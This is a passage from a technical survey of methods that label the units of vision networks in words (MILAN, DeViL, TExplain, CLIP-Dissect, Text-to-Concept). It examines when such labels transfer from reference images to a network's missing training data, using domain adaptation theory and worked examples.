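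Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement with the human descriptions by BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's representations of their words, so paraphrases can score well. They tested MILAN on each of the four classifiers in turn, after training it on all the other networks. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.27 to 0.34 for the captioner without the subtraction and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of correct labels. People's descriptions of the same unit scored only 0.17 to 0.27 against each other, lower than MILAN's scored against them. This may simply be because short, general phrases are easier to match. MILAN's phrases average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people's, and draw on about 1,000 distinct words, compared with 4,600.

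The table shows how well the captioner performs on units increasingly unlike its training examples. For the first six rows, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on 90% of each network's units and tested it on the rest.

| Captioner trained on units from | Tested on units from | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | The same network | 0.39 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | The same network | 0.47 |
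| ResNet-152, ImageNet | The same network | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | The same network | 0.28 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | The same network | 0.49 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | The same network | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | ResNet-152 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-152 | AlexNet | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks | Transformer (DINO) | 0.34 |
| ImageNet networks | Places365 networks | 0.30 |
| Places365 networks | ImageNet networks | 0.33 |
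| Classifiers | BigGAN | 0.34 |
| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 |

Scores within a network, weighted by the number of test units, average 0.42 for the three Places365 networks and 0.41 for the three ImageNet networks. A captioner trained only on networks from the other dataset scores 0.30 on the Places365 networks and 0.33 on the ImageNet ones. Much of this drop may come from changing the network rather than the dataset, because scores were only 0.31 to 0.38 when the training set left out a single classifier but kept other networks from its dataset. The move from Places365 to ImageNet is also easier than it seems, because the captioner's own image network had already been trained on ImageNet.

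MILAN's average score hides some individual failures. It labeled a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, "noodle dishes", and one that people described as "sea life" "similar color patterns". *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compared versions of MILAN trained on different seed networks. A version trained only on Places365 units had trouble with concepts such as spiders in an ImageNet network, and a version trained only on ImageNet units labeled a bus unit "vehicles". Oikarinen and Weng were promoting a rival method and judged these labels themselves, but one would expect such errors from a captioner trained on few descriptions of these concepts.

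### Which images the held-out networks processed

For someone without the training data, it matters which images Hernandez and colleagues used to find each held-out unit's top-activating regions. Their paper pairs each network with one dataset, and the natural reading is that the regions came from that dataset, at least for the classifiers and DINO, though the paper does not say so outright. BigGAN generates images instead of taking them as input, so its regions presumably came from its own output.

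If that reading is right, Hernandez and colleagues tested transfer from ImageNet to Places365 by running a Places365 network on Places365 images, collecting the regions that most excited each unit, and passing them to a captioner trained on descriptions of ImageNet regions. The images were new to the captioner, but the test still required access to Places365. The score of 0.30 is therefore evidence that the explainer can move to new data, but it doesn't show how good the descriptions would be if the target network had to run on images from another dataset. One could test this by running the Places365 network on ImageNet images, captioning the regions that excite its units there, and comparing the captions with what people wrote about the Places365 regions.

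In one application, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN on 12 networks trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces, but chose the top-activating regions from unblurred images. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching units by hand. They report 142 face-selective units in these networks and 213 in comparable networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Because the descriptions are based on unblurred images, they can help an auditor who wants to know whether a network will respond to clear faces after deployment. The word "face" would be misleading as a guide to the training data, where the faces were blurred.

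### DeViL

MILAN's captioner can describe only what is visible in the top-activating regions. DeViL instead translates the target network's features into text. Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeVil*, train a transformer that converts feature vectors into a short sequence of vectors $\hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_n$, with $n = 10$ in most experiments. A language model called OPT-125M treats these as the beginning of a text and continues with a sentence. Both the vision network and the language model stay frozen. Training adjusts only the translator, to increase the probability of an image's caption, whose words or word fragments are $t_1, t_2, \dots$:

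$$\sum_k \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(t_k \mid \hat p_1, \dots, \hat p_n, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

The images come from CC3M, a collection of three million captioned web images. Captions are much easier to obtain than masks or descriptions of units. But as with LaViSE, each new target network requires new training, which takes about 24 hours on a single A100 processor. One translator can be used for several layers.

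Dani and colleagues want to know what the network represents at one place in an image, but a caption describes the whole image. During training, they average a layer's feature vectors over all positions and pair the average with the caption. In use, the translator receives the vector from a single position. If an image shows a pizza on a table with people around it, the average mixes all of these, while the vector from the bottom left corner may represent mostly pizza. The translator therefore has to describe vectors unlike those it was trained on.

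Dani and colleagues narrow this gap with dropout, the random removal of inputs during training. Spatial dropout removes positions before the averaging, so the translator trains on more varied averages. Layer dropout removes whole layers, because the translator trains on several layers together but may later have to describe one alone. Both use a rate of 0.5. The table shows the effect on captions for a transformer's features, measured by CIDEr, which scores similarity to human captions.

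| Dropout in training | CIDEr, last layer only | CIDEr, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Layer | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Layer and spatial | 75.9 | 86.3 |

Without layer dropout, the translator fails almost completely when given a single layer. This shows how badly an explainer can perform on an unfamiliar kind of input, even when the images and the target network stay the same. Spatial dropout adds only about two points, and the captions in this test describe whole images, so the scores do not measure descriptions of single positions. At a dropout rate of 0.5, an average over a 7 by 7 layer still combines about half of the 49 positions. If positions are dropped independently, training almost never includes a position on its own, so much of the gap between the training inputs and single positions probably remains.

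Dani and colleagues checked the local descriptions by comparing descriptions of the centre of an image with crops of different sizes. Descriptions from an early layer best matched crops of 64 by 64 pixels, and those from the last layer best matched the full image. They conclude that later layers represent more global content. But the translator learned to write captions of whole scenes, and the result would look the same if the last layer's descriptions were such captions.

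DeViL also uses its translator to compute the probability of a chosen word at each position, to map where the network represents that word. If the map for a class name is faithful, deleting the marked pixels should quickly reduce the classifier's confidence in that class. For the last layer of a ResNet-50, DeViL's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.466, compared with 0.342 for Grad-CAM, an established attribution method that uses gradients. DeViL's maps are therefore less faithful to the classifier than Grad-CAM's, but they can also be made for words outside the classifier's own classes.

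On MILAN's data, DeViL has a mean BERTScore of 0.382 over the 13 tests, compared with 0.362 for MILAN. It scores 0.33 from ImageNet to Places365 and 0.32 in the other direction. These scores are weak evidence that DeViL can translate a target model's features, because it did not use those features in these tests. Dani and colleagues gave it the masked top-activating images, encoded by a separate vision network, so it worked as a captioner, much like MILAN. ClipCap, an ordinary captioning model, scored 0.381, although DeViL did better on other measures of similarity to the human-written text.

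### TExplain

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar design with a simpler translator and more data. The translator is a network of three linear layers that converts the features of a frozen vision transformer into input for a frozen language model. It is trained on 14 million captioned images from five collections. A single generated sentence may contain invented details, so TExplain samples 1,000 sentences for each image and keeps the most frequent words. These words describe what the classifier's features as a whole contain about one image, or about a class if the words from many images are combined, but they do not label individual units.

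For the fish class of one dataset, the word "water" appeared more often than the word for the fish, and Taghanaki and colleagues inferred that the classifier relies on the background. They tested a similar idea on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. They selected the training images for which the most frequent word was not "bird", masked the area that the word referred to, and trained the classifier further on the masked images. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose from 89.8% to 95.6%. MaskTune, an earlier method that masks every training image, reached 95.2%, and the results varied by several points between runs.

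The improvement shows that TExplain's words are useful for finding problematic images. It is weaker evidence that the words describe the classifier, since a captioner with no connection to the classifier could also have picked out pictures dominated by water. Taghanaki and colleagues recommend further checks that the language model's biases do not affect the explanations.

### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained together on captioned images so that a picture and its caption have similar vectors. This lets it estimate how well any word fits any picture. Oikarinen and Weng's method, CLIP-Dissect, uses these estimates in place of human annotators and requires no training. It needs a target network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default 20,000 common English ones. The words don't have to come from the image dataset.

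1. Compute the similarity between CLIP's vector for every image and its vector for every word, and convert each image's similarities into probabilities $p(t \mid x)$ over the word list.
2. Run the target network on the same images and average each unit's activation map, which gives one number per image.
3. For each unit, choose the word whose pattern of scores across the images best matches the unit's pattern of activation.

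Plain cosine similarity works poorly for the last step, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng obtained the best results with a soft version of MILAN's objective:

$$s(t) = \sum_x \log\bigl(1 + m(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\bigr) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

The weight $m(x)$ is the assumed probability that image $x$ shows what the unit detects. It falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. All other images have weight 0, so each adds $\log 1 = 0$. $p(t)$ is high for words that also fit the top images of other units in the layer. Oikarinen and Weng set $\lambda$ to 1.

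The soft weights limit how much one odd image can lower a word's sum. If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0 for the hundredth image, the sum falls by only 3.5, since $\log(1 - 0.97) = -3.5$. For the top image, it falls by 6.2. If $m(x)$ were 1, the drop would have no limit, and one mismatch could exclude a word that fits the other 99 images.

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on output units, because the correct answer for each one is its class name. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, they used the 1,000 class names as the word list and ImageNet validation images, which come from the same collection as the training data. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 95% of units with the soft objective and 15.9% with cosine similarity. For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, they used Broden images and limited the test to the 267 classes that Broden also names. CLIP-Dissect was right for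 58% of these and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection had the human labels for the images.

Hidden units have no correct labels to compare against. Oikarinen and Weng found that, on average, 65.5% of the labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons were a good match. The averaging in step 2 discards where in the image a unit responds, which makes small patterns harder to identify. The method also works only for subjects that CLIP handles well, and Oikarinen and Weng note that it may fail on astronomical images. It labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection. A later method from the same laboratory, *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), generates free-form descriptions with language models and reports better results than all three.

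CLIP-Dissect and MILAN both record the target network's response to each image and use another model to describe the network's units in words. Neither method can tell apart two units that respond to the same reference images for different reasons.

### Text-to-Concept

It is also possible to connect the target's features to CLIP directly. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pass the same images through the target network and CLIP's image network, and fit a linear map from one set of vectors to the other. If $f(x)$ is the target's feature vector for image $x$ and $c(x)$ is CLIP's, the map minimises the average squared error over $N$ images:

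$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \lVert W^\top f(x) + b - c(x) \rVert^2$$

After that, anyone can compare the mapped features with CLIP's vector for any phrase, such as "red food" or "in a tree". Fitting the map requires no captions or labels. Moayeri and colleagues restricted it to a linear function because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the features. For a ResNet-50, the map has about a million parameters, whereas the translator in DeViL's main experiments has 88 million. A large translator can more easily learn associations that aren't in the target's features, so success with a small one is better evidence that the information was already there.

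The mapped features can classify images into categories that the target model was never trained to predict. Self-supervised transformers trained on ImageNet without labels reached 85% accuracy on a task with 17 broad categories. Most networks recognised digits only slightly better than chance, and Moayeri and colleagues suggest that networks trained on ImageNet may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another.

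They also tried fitting the map with labels, so that each image's mapped vector would be closest to CLIP's vector for its class name. This is closer to how LaViSE is trained. Accuracy was about 5% better than with the version that matches CLIP's image vectors on tasks related to ImageNet, but about 11% worse on unrelated tasks, such as recognising textures and colours. Training towards a fixed list of names apparently discards information that isn't needed to tell those names apart. This is a reason to prefer matching image vectors when the target's concepts are uncertain.

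These experiments do not show that borrowed images are sufficient. Moayeri and colleagues fitted the maps on ImageNet's training images, and all of their target networks except the CLIP models had been trained on them too. The test closest to using borrowed images fitted a map on only some of the classes. Images from about a third of the classes were enough to recover the full accuracy, so the map extends to kinds of objects that were absent when it was fitted. But this test mapped to another ImageNet network instead of CLIP, and the images of the remaining classes still came from the same collection. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that a classifier may not need images at all if one can find a map that reproduces its output layer from CLIP's vectors for the class names, but they leave this for future work.

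*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still builds on such maps and adds a check of each map's quality. It also points out that CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space. A picture and a word that fits it perfectly can therefore have a low similarity score, which is informative mainly when compared with the scores for other words or pictures.

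### What each method needs

All of these methods, including the two that train nothing, have to run the target network on images. The last column shows whether the images in the main experiments were the target's training data, which affects how far the results apply when that data is missing.

| Method | What someone trains | Images and annotation | Work for a new target network | Target's own training data in the experiments |
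|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Nothing | Images with concept masks | Run it on the annotated images | No |
| LaViSE | A mapping from features to word vectors | Images with concept labels and masks or boxes | Train a new mapping for each layer | With COCO only |
| MILAN | A captioner | Top-activating regions of seven seed networks, with human descriptions | Find its top-activating regions in some set of images | Apparently yes, except with blurred faces |
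| DeViL | A translator to a language model | 3 million captioned images | Train a new translator | No, for the ImageNet network |
| TExplain | A translator to a language model | 14 million captioned images | Train a new translator | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | Nothing | Unlabelled images and a word list | Run it on the images | No, but partly images from the same collection |
| Text-to-Concept | A linear map to CLIP | Unlabelled images | Fit a new map | Yes |

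## What must be true for the explanation to transfer

When an explainer runs a network on Broden and labels a filter "lamp", the label may mean only that the filter responds to lamps in images like Broden's, or it may mean that the filter also responds to lamps in the training data $D$. People who lack $D$ usually want the second, stronger claim. For example, a hospital with a diagnostic network may want to know whether the network learned to detect a disease or some quirk of its training images.

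A unit is a fixed function of the image, so its response to a photograph does not depend on whether that photograph was in $D$. But the explainer has the unit's responses to one set of images, and the stronger claim is about its responses to another.

### What the weaker claim needs

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat a unit as a function $f(x)$ of the image and a concept as $c(x)$, the probability that the concept is present. A similarity score such as IoU measures how well $f$ and $c$ match over a distribution of images, and the unit's correct label is the concept with the highest score. Under this definition, a unit's correct label can be "lamp" for Broden and something else for $D$.

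In practice, people estimate the score from a finite number $n$ of reference images. Yan and colleagues prove that if the images are independent draws from the distribution, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimates for all concepts in a list $C$ are within $r$ of their true values. If the score is accuracy, meaning the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present, then

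$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is 0.023, and the true score of the chosen concept is at most 0.046 below that of the best one. But accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts. A unit that is active in 1% of images and a concept that appears in a different 1% agree on 98% of them. For IoU, $n$ counts only the images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With only 100 such images, $r$ is 0.23, which is too large to be informative when Network Dissection's cut-off is 0.04. This is a worst-case figure for scores that count images, whereas Network Dissection counts pixels, so its typical errors are probably smaller. Even so, a large reference dataset can contain too few examples of a rare concept to support even the weaker claim.

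Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is. They resample the reference images 100 times with replacement, label the unit each time, and collect the most frequent labels until they account for 95 of the 100 runs. For an ImageNet network, Network Dissection's labels varied less than CLIP-Dissect's. A stable label doesn't depend much on which reference images happened to be in the set, but it can still be wrong for $D$, because resampling can't add kinds of images that the reference dataset lacks, such as X-rays.

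Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that people can use such explanations only for images from the same distribution as the reference dataset. That is often enough for someone who wants to know how a network will behave in use, because they can choose reference images that resemble the ones it will process. The weaker claim still requires a vocabulary with a suitable word and an explainer whose words depend on the target network. The stronger claim also requires two conditions on how the reference images relate to $D$.

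### Four premises for the stronger claim

1. **Coverage:** the reference images produce the activations that the training images produced.
2. **Constant meaning:** the same activation pattern goes with the same concept in both datasets.
3. **Vocabulary:** the available words can express that concept.
4. **Dependence on the network:** the target network's features determine the words.

The following examples are about a network that detects disease in chest X-rays, and only one premise fails in each.

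Suppose a unit in a chest X-ray network responds to fluid around the lungs, and someone explains the network with holiday photographs. The vocabulary includes the medical term, but no photograph produces the activations that fluid in an X-ray does. The explainer has only the unit's faint responses to things like hazy horizons at sea, so it labels the unit "horizon". This label fairly describes the unit's top-activating photographs but is useless to the hospital. Network Dissection's threshold would not reveal the lack of coverage, because it selects the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses, however weak they are.

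X-rays from another hospital would solve that problem, but the meaning of an activation could still change. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A unit might also respond to small bright patches in the upper chest, which were metal markers placed on patients by technicians in the training images but are pacemakers in the reference images. Both sets produce the same activations, and the explainer labels the unit "pacemaker". The label "small bright patch" would have been right for both hospitals. Descriptions of appearance may therefore transfer better than names of objects, although they are less informative to a doctor.

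The vocabulary premise can fail even when the reference X-rays come from the same hospital as the training data. If annotators marked only organs and bones, the unit that responds to fluid gets the label "lung", because that is the annotated region it overlaps most. A minimum score might not prevent this, since the fluid is next to the lung and the overlap could be large. Yan and colleagues' guarantee that a set of candidate labels contains the right one holds only if the right one is in the concept list.

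The explainer's words may also have little to do with the network. If nearly every reference X-ray comes from intensive care and shows a breathing tube, an explainer with a powerful language model can reach a low training loss by outputting "breathing tube" for any input. It would give this label to a unit that responds to ribs, and to every unit of a different network. In Yang and colleagues' control with random weights, an explainer that ignored the features would have scored as well on the random network as on the trained one.

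In practice, it can be hard to tell which premise has failed. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with two reference datasets, 60 received very different labels. Either poor coverage or a change in meaning could explain the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) labels components that a second network extracts from a vision model's activations, and similarly reports that the labels fit unfamiliar kinds of images less well than familiar ones.

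### Three gaps in the word "transfer"

When Yang and colleagues write that LaViSE transfers its mapping to a new domain, the word "transfers" covers three separate steps beyond the data the explainer was trained on:

- **From reference images to training images.** The explainer learns from one set of images, and people use its labels to describe the network's behaviour on another.
- **From annotated regions to single units.** The explainer trains on the features of marked regions, but people use it to label single filters.
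- **From annotated words to new words.** The labels can include words that no annotator used.

Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, LaViSE's high precision on COCO is no evidence that it works without the training data, because COCO was also the reference dataset, so there was no gap between the images. Network Dissection matches units directly with annotated words, so only the gap between the images affects it. MILAN doesn't need the step from regions to units, but it has to describe units of networks that were not among its seed networks.

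Domain adaptation theory studies models trained on one kind of data and used on another. It addresses only the first of these gaps, because domain shift is a difference between sets of images.

### Covariate shift and importance weights

Let $z$ be the activation pattern that an explainer receives and $t$ the concept label. Covariate shift in the activations means that patterns occur with different frequencies in the two datasets, but each pattern has the same relation to the labels:

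$$p_B(z) \neq p_D(z), \qquad p_B(t \mid z) = p_D(t \mid z)$$

The equation on the right is a precise version of the premise of constant meaning. It seems obviously true for images, since a picture of a lamp shows a lamp in any dataset. But Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, show that it can hold for images and fail for features. Many images can produce the same pattern $z$, and the probability of a label given $z$ is an average over all of them:

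$$p_D(t \mid z) = \frac{\int_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} p(t \mid x)\, p_D(x)\, dx}{\int_{x:\,\phi(x)=z} p_D(x)\, dx}$$

Here $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features. The average depends on how common each image is, so it can differ between datasets even when every image has the same label in both. Johansson and colleagues note that equality holds in general only if $\phi$ is invertible, meaning the features determine the image exactly. Invertibility is unrealistic for the later layers of a classifier. ResNet-18 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 25,088 activations in its last convolutional layer, and many different images produce nearly the same activations.

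In the example of the bright patch, suppose that 100 images in each dataset produce the same pattern:

| | Marker | Pacemaker | Probability of "marker" given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Reference dataset | 10 | 90 | 0.10 |

The explainer learns the wrong word for the training data because the features do not distinguish the two objects and the objects' frequencies differ between the datasets. This happens even though every image is labelled correctly and both datasets contain both objects.

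If the meaning of each pattern does stay constant, importance weighting can correct for the difference in frequencies. Each reference example counts in proportion to

$$w(z) = \frac{p_D(z)}{p_B(z)}$$

Suppose patterns caused by fluid make up 20% of the training data and 2% of the reference dataset, and an explainer is wrong on 30% of the fluid patterns and 5% of all others. Its error rate on the reference dataset is $0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.05$, or 5.5%. Fluid patterns get a weight of $0.20/0.02 = 10$ and the others $0.80/0.98$, about 0.82. The weighted error rate is $0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 10\%$, which equals the error rate on the training data.

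The same weights can be used to train the explainer. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) shows that, with enough data, these weights are the best choice when a model is too simple to represent the true relation between inputs and outputs. A model that can represent the relation does better with equal weights. Weighting should therefore matter most for a small explainer, such as a linear map, which cannot fit every pattern well and should be most accurate on those that are common in $D$.

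Weights cannot make up for a lack of coverage. Johansson and colleagues require sufficient support, which means that every pattern that occurs in $D$ must have at least some minimum density $\epsilon$ in the reference dataset. If a pattern is missing from the reference dataset, there is no example to weight. If it is very rare, the estimate becomes unstable. For example, if fluid patterns appeared in 0.02% of a reference dataset of 10,000 images, there would be only two such images. With a weight of 1,000 each, a fifth of the weighted error would depend on them.

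The weights also require $p_D(z)$, which nobody can compute without images from $D$. Someone with unlabelled images from the same domain can run the network on them and estimate the ratio, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely those images match $D$.

### A bound on the explainer's error

A result by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how badly a model can do on data unlike its training examples. It doesn't assume that labels have the same relation to the inputs in both domains. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an activation pattern comes from a region with a lamp. For an explainer $h$ from a class $H$ of possible explainers (all linear ones, for example), the bound is

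$$\varepsilon_D(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_B(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(B, D) + \lambda$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the error rates on the training data and the reference dataset. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ compares how often two explainers disagree in the two datasets. It is twice the largest difference in disagreement that any pair from $H$ can produce. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on both datasets that any single explainer in $H$ achieves.

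To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the explainer that achieves $\lambda$. On the training data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the training data exceeds their rate on the reference dataset by at most half the divergence. On the reference dataset, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\varepsilon_B(h) + \varepsilon_B(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound, since $\lambda = \varepsilon_B(h^*) + \varepsilon_D(h^*)$.

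Annotated reference images held out of training are enough to estimate the reference error $\varepsilon_B(h)$ without $D$. Estimating the divergence requires images from $D$'s domain, but no labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell which dataset each example came from. If the best classifier in a class misclassifies 10% of the examples from each dataset, the related $H$-divergence is $2 \times (1 - 0.1 - 0.1) = 1.6$, close to the maximum of 2. If it does no better than guessing, the divergence is 0. The estimate tends to be too low, because a classifier trained in practice may not be the best one and $d_{H\Delta H}$ is at least as large as this simpler divergence. A low value is therefore only mildly reassuring, though a high value is still a clear warning.

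Johansson and colleagues give an abstract example of how a low divergence can mislead, adapted here to images of objects. Suppose every reference image shows either a lamp or a plant, but not both, while every training image shows both or neither. An explainer that uses only the plant feature, answering "no lamp" when there is a plant and "lamp" when there isn't, is always right on the reference images and always wrong on the training images. If plants appear in half the images of each dataset, comparing that feature alone finds no difference between the datasets. The explainer fails because the reference images don't cover the combinations found in the training images.

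Computing $\lambda$ requires concept labels for images from $D$'s domain, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of these would not need to borrow labels from elsewhere. In their experiments on classifying product reviews as positive or negative, they ignored $\lambda$ because they assumed a single classifier could do well on all kinds of products. A similar assumption is riskier for activations. If every image produced the bright-patch pattern with the frequencies in the table above, the divergence would be 0, and no number of unlabelled images would reveal a problem. But an explainer that answered "marker" would be wrong on 90% of reference images and 5% of training images, for a combined error of 0.95, and the opposite answer would give 1.05.

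Neither a small divergence nor a small $\lambda$ is enough on its own. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes theorems showing that if only one of the two is small, a learner's error can exceed one half with a probability above one half, even when covariate shift holds.

The bound is also too loose to be useful in most cases. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabelled examples per dataset adds a term to the bound that grows with the complexity of $H$. For linear explainers on 512 features, with 100,000 examples from each dataset and 95% confidence, I get about 1.4 for this term alone, which is already above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

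It is more useful for identifying what matters. In experiments with reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that product types with a higher estimated divergence led to higher error.

### Why a low error does not make a unit's label correct

The bound limits how often an explainer misjudges activation patterns from the training images, but a unit's label can be wrong even when this error rate is low. Suppose an explainer is wrong on 1% of 100,000 images. If each label depends on a unit's 25 top-activating images, those 1,000 errors could include every image behind the labels of 40 units. Errors might well concentrate this way for units that detect something rare. Labels can also be right when the error rate is high, because LaViSE keeps the words that recur across images, and scattered mistakes can cancel out.

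The bound also assumes that the explainer receives the same kind of input in both datasets. Even a perfect score on regions from the training images would not test LaViSE's step from regions to units.

An explainer can also predict a concept accurately from things that merely accompany it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's activations. For each of 148 kinds of object in Broden, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second probe to distinguish images that the first had wrongly flagged as containing the object from other images without it. The second probe for "horse" therefore had no horses among its training examples.

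On new images, the standard probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 81% and the second probes with 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two probes for each object also pointed in similar directions in activation space, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet". Some of the wrongly flagged images may have shown things that look like the object, such as cows in the case of horses, so the second probes could have learned part of its appearance as well as its usual surroundings. Either way, they reached this accuracy without any examples of the concept. A probe that mostly detects fields could seem to detect horses wherever horses stand in fields, and this could happen even if the reference images were the training images themselves.

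## How the choice of reference images changes the explanation

Changing only the reference images can change a unit's label. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for accordions, about 6 for radiators and much less for everything else. Accordions appear in 2% of the training images. The reference dataset has 20,000 images, of which 20 (0.1%) show an accordion and 600 (3%) show a radiator.

In the training data, the top 0.5% of images all show accordions, so any sensible procedure would label the unit "accordion". In the reference dataset, the top 0.5% is 100 images, of which only 20 show accordions and the other 80 show radiators. But the top 15 images all show accordions, so the label also depends on how many images the explainer uses. The table applies four rules to this reference dataset.

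| Rule | "Accordion" | "Radiator" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object in the top 15 images | 15 | 0 | Accordion |
| Most common object in the top 100 images | 20 | 80 | Radiator |
| CLIP-Dissect's sum over the top 100 images | −323 | −109 | Radiator |
| IoU, counting whole images instead of pixels | 0.20 | 0.13 | Accordion |

The CLIP-Dissect row assumes that CLIP always gives the right object a probability of 1 and the other 0, and it leaves out the correction for words that fit many units. IoU favours "accordion" because the 520 radiators that the unit didn't select lower the score for "radiator". If the dataset had 200 radiators instead of 600, the IoU for "radiator" would rise to 80/220, or 0.36, and the label would change to "radiator".

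In this example, accordions produce the same activation in both datasets, so the activation's meaning doesn't change. The reference dataset contains accordions, but they are rare. Giving each accordion an importance weight of 20 (2% divided by 0.1%) would solve the problem, but calculating that weight requires knowing how common accordions were in the training data. If the reference dataset had no accordions, all four rules would return "radiator".

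Explainers also differ in how they rank images, because they have to reduce each activation map to one number, usually its maximum or its average. A 7 by 7 map with one cell at 10 and the rest at 0 has a maximum of 10 and an average of about 0.2, while a map filled with ones has 1 for both. The image with the small, strong pattern therefore ranks higher by maximum but lower by average. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, notes that papers choose differently, with little or no justification.

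### One scene classifier and two halves of Broden

Ramaswamy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on real networks. They explained a single ResNet-18, trained on Places365, using two datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and parts. All three kinds of explanation they used changed considerably with the dataset.

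The Network Dissection comparison covers the 123 units that passed the cut-off of 0.04 on both datasets. According to the main text, 60 of these units got very different labels, but the appendix lists 69. The table shows five of the 69, with each label's score on each dataset.

| Unit | ADE20k label | Its score on ADE20k | Its score on Pascal | Pascal label | Its score on Pascal | Its score on ADE20k |
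|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 | Pool table | 0.069 | 0.000 | Horse | 0.171 | 0.011 |
| 446 | Pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.000 |
| 257 | Tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | Bus | 0.279 | 0.000 |
| 172 | Car | 0.055 | 0.015 | Bus | 0.101 | 0.000 |
| 337 | Water | 0.072 | 0.053 | Boat | 0.109 | 0.031 |

Neither dataset is the network's training data, so the comparison doesn't show which label is right. But "pool table" and "horse" can't both fully describe unit 239, so at least one of them, and possibly both, poorly describes what the unit learned from Places365.

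Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude, partly from this disagreement, that such explanations hold only for the reference dataset's distribution. But the disagreement could have other causes, which would lead to different advice.

One possible explanation for the differing labels is that many units respond to several concepts, and each dataset reveals whichever of these is common in it. Unit 239, for example, might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues rejected this explanation because in only 7 of the 69 units did both labels score above 0.04 on the same dataset. However, this test can't detect a second concept that is rare in the dataset. Network Dissection selects about 0.5% of the total image area, so a concept that covers only 0.02% of the area can score at most 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, even if the unit responds to every example of it. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images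 but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If a dog typically fills 4% of the picture, dogs cover 0.02% of ADE20k, and a unit that responded to every dog and also to something more common could not score above 0.04 for dogs. The low scores are therefore consistent with units that respond to several concepts as well as with units that respond to one.

The two datasets also use different names for some objects. Eighteen of the 69 units have "bus", "train" or "airplane" as their Pascal label, and in every case that word scores exactly 0 on ADE20k. Among the units that Ramaswamy and colleagues counted as matching, the ADE20k labels for these objects are "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane". They seem to have looked up words that ADE20k doesn't use. Unit 257 could still have received the ADE20k label "autobus". It got "tent" instead, but with a score of only 0.042, and "autobus" may have scored just below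 that.

Some of the disagreements are also mild or unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues counted "car" and "bus" as radically different but "runway" and "airplane" as similar. In 35 of the 69 units, at least one label scored below 0.05, so a slightly different sample of images might have changed that label.

These points suggest that 60 or 69 is too high a count of units whose label depends on the content of the images. But the comparison covers only the 123 of the layer's 512 units that passed on both datasets. It leaves out every unit that got a label from only one, though these are also cases of disagreement. For example, a unit might look like a clear horse detector on Pascal and like nothing in particular on ADE20k.

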